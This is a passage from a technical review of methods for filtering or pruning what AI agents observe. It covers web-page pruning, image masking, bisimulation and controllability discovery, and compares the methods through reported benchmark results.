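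The method needs observations that can be divided into independent facts. A NetHack inventory divides easily, but a WebShop product description may not. People also have to supply the expert attempts.

### Pruning web pages

Agents that use real websites have much more to read. *Prune4Web* (2025) reports that a typical page contains 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each step, it generates a short program that scores every element of the page, which cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 25 to 50. *FocusAgent* (2025) uses a language model to choose which lines to keep. One version of its prompt includes both a warning that returning too little leads to failure and an instruction to remove any line the model is unsure about.

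Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, measured how little a pruning method has to delete to cause a failure. They took successful attempts, removed the parts of a page that the agent had reported using, and ran the agent again. When it failed twice, they looked for a smaller set of parts whose removal still caused an error. These sets averaged 1.9 parts in WorkArena, a test of office software, and 1.5 in WebLinx, a test of web browsing. A part could be as small as the text on a button.

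FocusAgent prunes carefully but slowly, taking 106 seconds to shorten one WorkArena page, while simple programs took about 0.1 seconds. Enomoto and colleagues tuned a program for each benchmark, which made the agent 2.2 times as fast per step in WorkArena and 3.1 times as fast in WebLinx, but the agent kept only 84% and 89% of its original success rate, respectively. The text on the page mattered most in WebLinx, while the page's underlying code mattered more in WorkArena, so a program tuned for one could easily delete what an agent needs in the other.

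Pruning does not reliably make agents more successful. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) applied the same rule-based pruning to three web agents, each running on two models. All six combinations used fewer tokens, but success rose in three and fell slightly in the other three.

For software agents, *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reduces the risk of deleting something useful by having the agent write a new hint about its current goal each round. The agent can also turn pruning off while it explores.

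### Training on pruned pages

In *Weasel*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the reverse of the Meta experiment. They trained three models to imitate recorded web browsing, using either full pages or only the part of each page around the element the expert had used. They then tested the agents on benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives success rates in per cent, after training on full pages and then on pruned ones.

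| Model | WebArena | MiniWob | WorkArena, easier tasks | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.7 → 8.6 | 44.6 → 47.7 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 136 → 62 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.3 → 4.8 | 28.6 → 28.2 | 3.3 → 2.7 | 80 → 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.2 → 12.7 | 59.4 → 40.3 | 33.3 → 15.5 | 88.5 → 44 |

Pruning at least halved the training time. It made little difference to the performance of the first two models but badly damaged that of the third, Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 35.2% of the WorkArena tasks, compared with less than 5% for each of the others. It kept nearly all of that skill when trained on full pages but lost more than half when trained on pruned ones. This fits the Meta hypothesis that richer observations protect existing skills.

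A simpler explanation is also that a model could learn to choose the middle element, because the pruning keeps an equal number of elements on each side of the correct one, which is therefore nearly always in the middle. That strategy would be useless on a full page. This pruning also requires knowing the correct element, so it is impossible at test time, and the agents had to handle pages unlike those they had trained on.

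The amount of training also mattered. When Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a random fifth of the pruned data, it scored 33.9% on WorkArena, so pruning does not always do this damage. The experiment used supervised training, and reinforcement learning might give a different result.

### Learning to mask an image

Researchers who train agents from camera images have studied filtering for longer. Many test their methods on the Distracting Control Suite (Stone et al.), whose six tasks include swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure walk.

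Each of the suite's three distractions has its own difficulty setting. The easy version uses four background videos, varies the camera's angles by up to 9 degrees, and shifts each colour channel by up to a tenth of its range. Together, the distractions lower scores more than their separate effects would suggest. One agent kept 80% of its score with a moving camera, 97% with changing colours and 87% with video backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 68% with all three, but it kept only 42%.

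*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2023) puts a small network called the Masker in front of the agent. The Masker produces a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and multiplies the pixel by it, so a value near 0 makes the pixel almost black. It adds only 0.2% to the agent's parameter count.

The Masker learns which pixels matter from the errors of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. If the Masker hides the pole that the agent is trying to balance, the critic's estimates get worse, so the Masker learns to leave the pole visible. The critic's errors don't train the Masker to hide an unchanging background in the same way, so Grooten and colleagues blended training images half-and-half with random photographs. The background then varied while the correct estimate stayed the same, so hiding the background made it easier for the critic to estimate future reward accurately.

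They tested the mask and the photographs separately and together. The table gives the average score, out of 1,000, on six tasks with unfamiliar video backgrounds.

| | No photographs in training | Photographs in training |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Mask | 183 | 664 |

The photographs alone raised the score by 306 points and the mask alone by 8. With the photographs in place, the mask added 183. In this experiment, the agent had to see irrelevant content in training before it could learn to remove it.

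Blending in the photographs also makes the real scene half as strong, so they are not pure distractors. During training, the agent acted on images without photographs, and only the updates to the critic, the Masker and the network that processes the image used the blended ones. This is similar to selective noise injection but quite different from the Meta experiments, where the agent had to act on the altered text. The test measured resistance to distractors in familiar tasks, not transfer to a different task.

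### Keeping only what affects the reward

A bisimulation method compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, that should leave out anything irrelevant to the task. Two situations are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar situations with the same probabilities. A walking figure in front of a beach is bisimilar to the same figure in front of a street, so both images should get the same latent state.

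Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, trained a network to produce such states. At each step t, their method, VIBES, tries to maximise

log [p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(zₜ | history)] + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

where z is the latent state, a the action and r the reward. The last term is high when the latent state contains enough information to predict the reward.

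The fraction compares two predictions of the next latent state. The first, p, uses only the previous latent state and action. The second, q, comes from an adversary network that can use the whole history of observations. If the latent state has lost information that helps predict what happens next, the adversary predicts better and the score falls, so training favors latent states that keep that information.

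The latent state's fixed size and random noise limit its capacity, which pressures the network to discard the beach. Nothing in this formula rewards the network for doing so.

On the Distracting Control Suite, VIBES averaged 701, compared with 599 for the best earlier method tested. DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing the whole image, scored 277. When Freed and colleagues gave VIBES a reconstruction objective, its score fell to 417. With neither that objective nor the adversary, it scored 606, so most of the benefit came from not having to reproduce the background.

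The largest improvement was in a task where an arm reaches for a randomly placed target. VIBES scored 930, and the best earlier method scored 598. Freed and colleagues think many methods focus on what the agent's actions affect and neglect the target, which the agent cannot move but has to find.

### Finding out what the agent can control

*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) presents interventional boundary discovery (IBD), a method that selects the parts of an observation that the agent's actions affect. IBD works on observations made up of separate numbers, such as joint angles and speeds.

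A statistical filter might keep the numbers most closely related to the agent's actions. This fails when a distractor and the actions have a common cause. Suppose that C is a hidden influence, and that

a = C + ξ, s′ = a + η, d = C + ε

where a is the action, s′ is a number the action really changes, d is a distractor, and the Greek letters are independent noise. If C and η have variance 1 and the other two noises have variance 0.1, the action has a correlation of 0.91 with the distractor and only 0.72 with s′. The filter would rank the distractor first, and collecting more data would not help.

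If the agent instead picks its actions at random, C no longer influences them. The correlation with the distractor drops to zero, while s′ still responds. IBD uses this difference:

1. Run 80 attempts of 200 steps with a simple, structured pattern of actions.
2. Run another 80 with completely random actions.
3. For each number in the observation, measure how much it typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps.
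4. Keep the numbers whose changes differ significantly between the two sets of attempts, after correcting for the many tests, and hide the rest.

With this mask, agents did about as well as agents with a perfect mask in 11 of 12 settings. In the hardest version of the arm-reaching task, the agent scored 907 with IBD, 8 with the full observation and 13 with a statistical filter. But in one version of a walking task, the agent scored higher with the full observation (902) than with IBD (792).

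Outside tasks like these, IBD has a weakness because it can hide things that matter but that the agent cannot control. For example, a shopping agent cannot change the price of a shirt, and a self-driving car cannot change a traffic light. IBD probably kept the target in the arm-reaching task because the simulator reports the target's position relative to the arm's tip, which changes as the arm moves. IBD is also harder to apply to text, since a sentence in ALFWorld has no fixed position that a mask could hide.

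### A puzzle that became easier with noise

Even a perfect filter might not produce the best results, because an agent that sees only relevant content can get stuck. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) used OpenAI's o1 model to control a robot arm working on a lockbox, a puzzle whose four moving parts block one another. The model received photographs, photographs with depth information, or an exact text description of each part's position.

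They describe performance as worst with the exact description, but the model solved eight of ten attempts with each type of observation, and the difference was in speed. It took up to 15 moves to reach that total with the exact description and 11 with ordinary photographs, even though it misread the result of its last move much more often with the photographs.

In a simulation with another model, GPT-4o, false feedback did affect the success rate. Zenkri and Brock misreported the result of each move with a set probability, without changing the puzzle itself. The model succeeded in 23.3% of 30 attempts with no false reports. Its success rate peaked at about 66% when 40% of reports were false, then fell as that share rose.

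Zenkri and Brock think the false reports helped the model break out of loops. When a part doesn't move, an accurate description stays the same, and the model tends to repeat the same sequence of moves. About 80% of attempts without noise contained such a loop, and the share was roughly a quarter lower at the best noise level. They present this as a possible explanation because the evidence is correlational.

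These false reports are misleading rather than irrelevant, and the model was not being trained. Still, new irrelevant sentences would also make each observation different from the last. Running the simulation with random distractors and accurate reports would show whether variety alone can break the loops.

### Adding or removing

The methods differ in what they cost and in how much work they require when the task changes.

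| Method | Main cost | When the task changes |
|---|---|---|
| State randomisation | Word lists and longer prompts in training | No filter to update |
| BLINDER | Expert attempts, and a second model at every turn | Can choose new facts for a similar task |
| Tuned pruning program | Tuning for each type of website | May need tuning again |
| MaDi | A small extra network | The Masker may need retraining |
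| VIBES | An adversary network in training | The latent state needs relearning |
| IBD | 32,000 steps of probing | May need new probing |

Pruning can pay for itself by making every later prompt shorter. State randomisation makes prompts longer in training and saves nothing afterwards.

The main advantage of adding content is that it leaves the original observation intact. If a shopping agent is asked to list the current promotions, a filter that deletes advertisements makes the task impossible, while an agent that has learned to skip advertisements can still read them when instructed to. Its training may lead it to skip them anyway, though, and the Meta researchers did not test their agents on tasks where the kind of content they had added was relevant.

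Filters that take the goal into account, such as BLINDER, are safer than a fixed mask. BLINDER worked with new objects and longer tasks in NetHack, but Nottingham and colleagues did not test a filter trained in one environment in a completely different one. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES may discard information that another task needs.

No published study appears to compare adding irrelevant content with removing it for language-model agents. MaDi comes closest, but it covers only images and resistance to distractors.

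WebShop would suit a direct comparison of the two approaches because its pages contain plenty to remove. A researcher could train separate groups of agents on original, cluttered and pruned pages, then test each group in the other environments. Testing every group on both full and pruned WebShop pages would also show whether combining the approaches works best, with agents trained on cluttered pages and given pruned ones in use.
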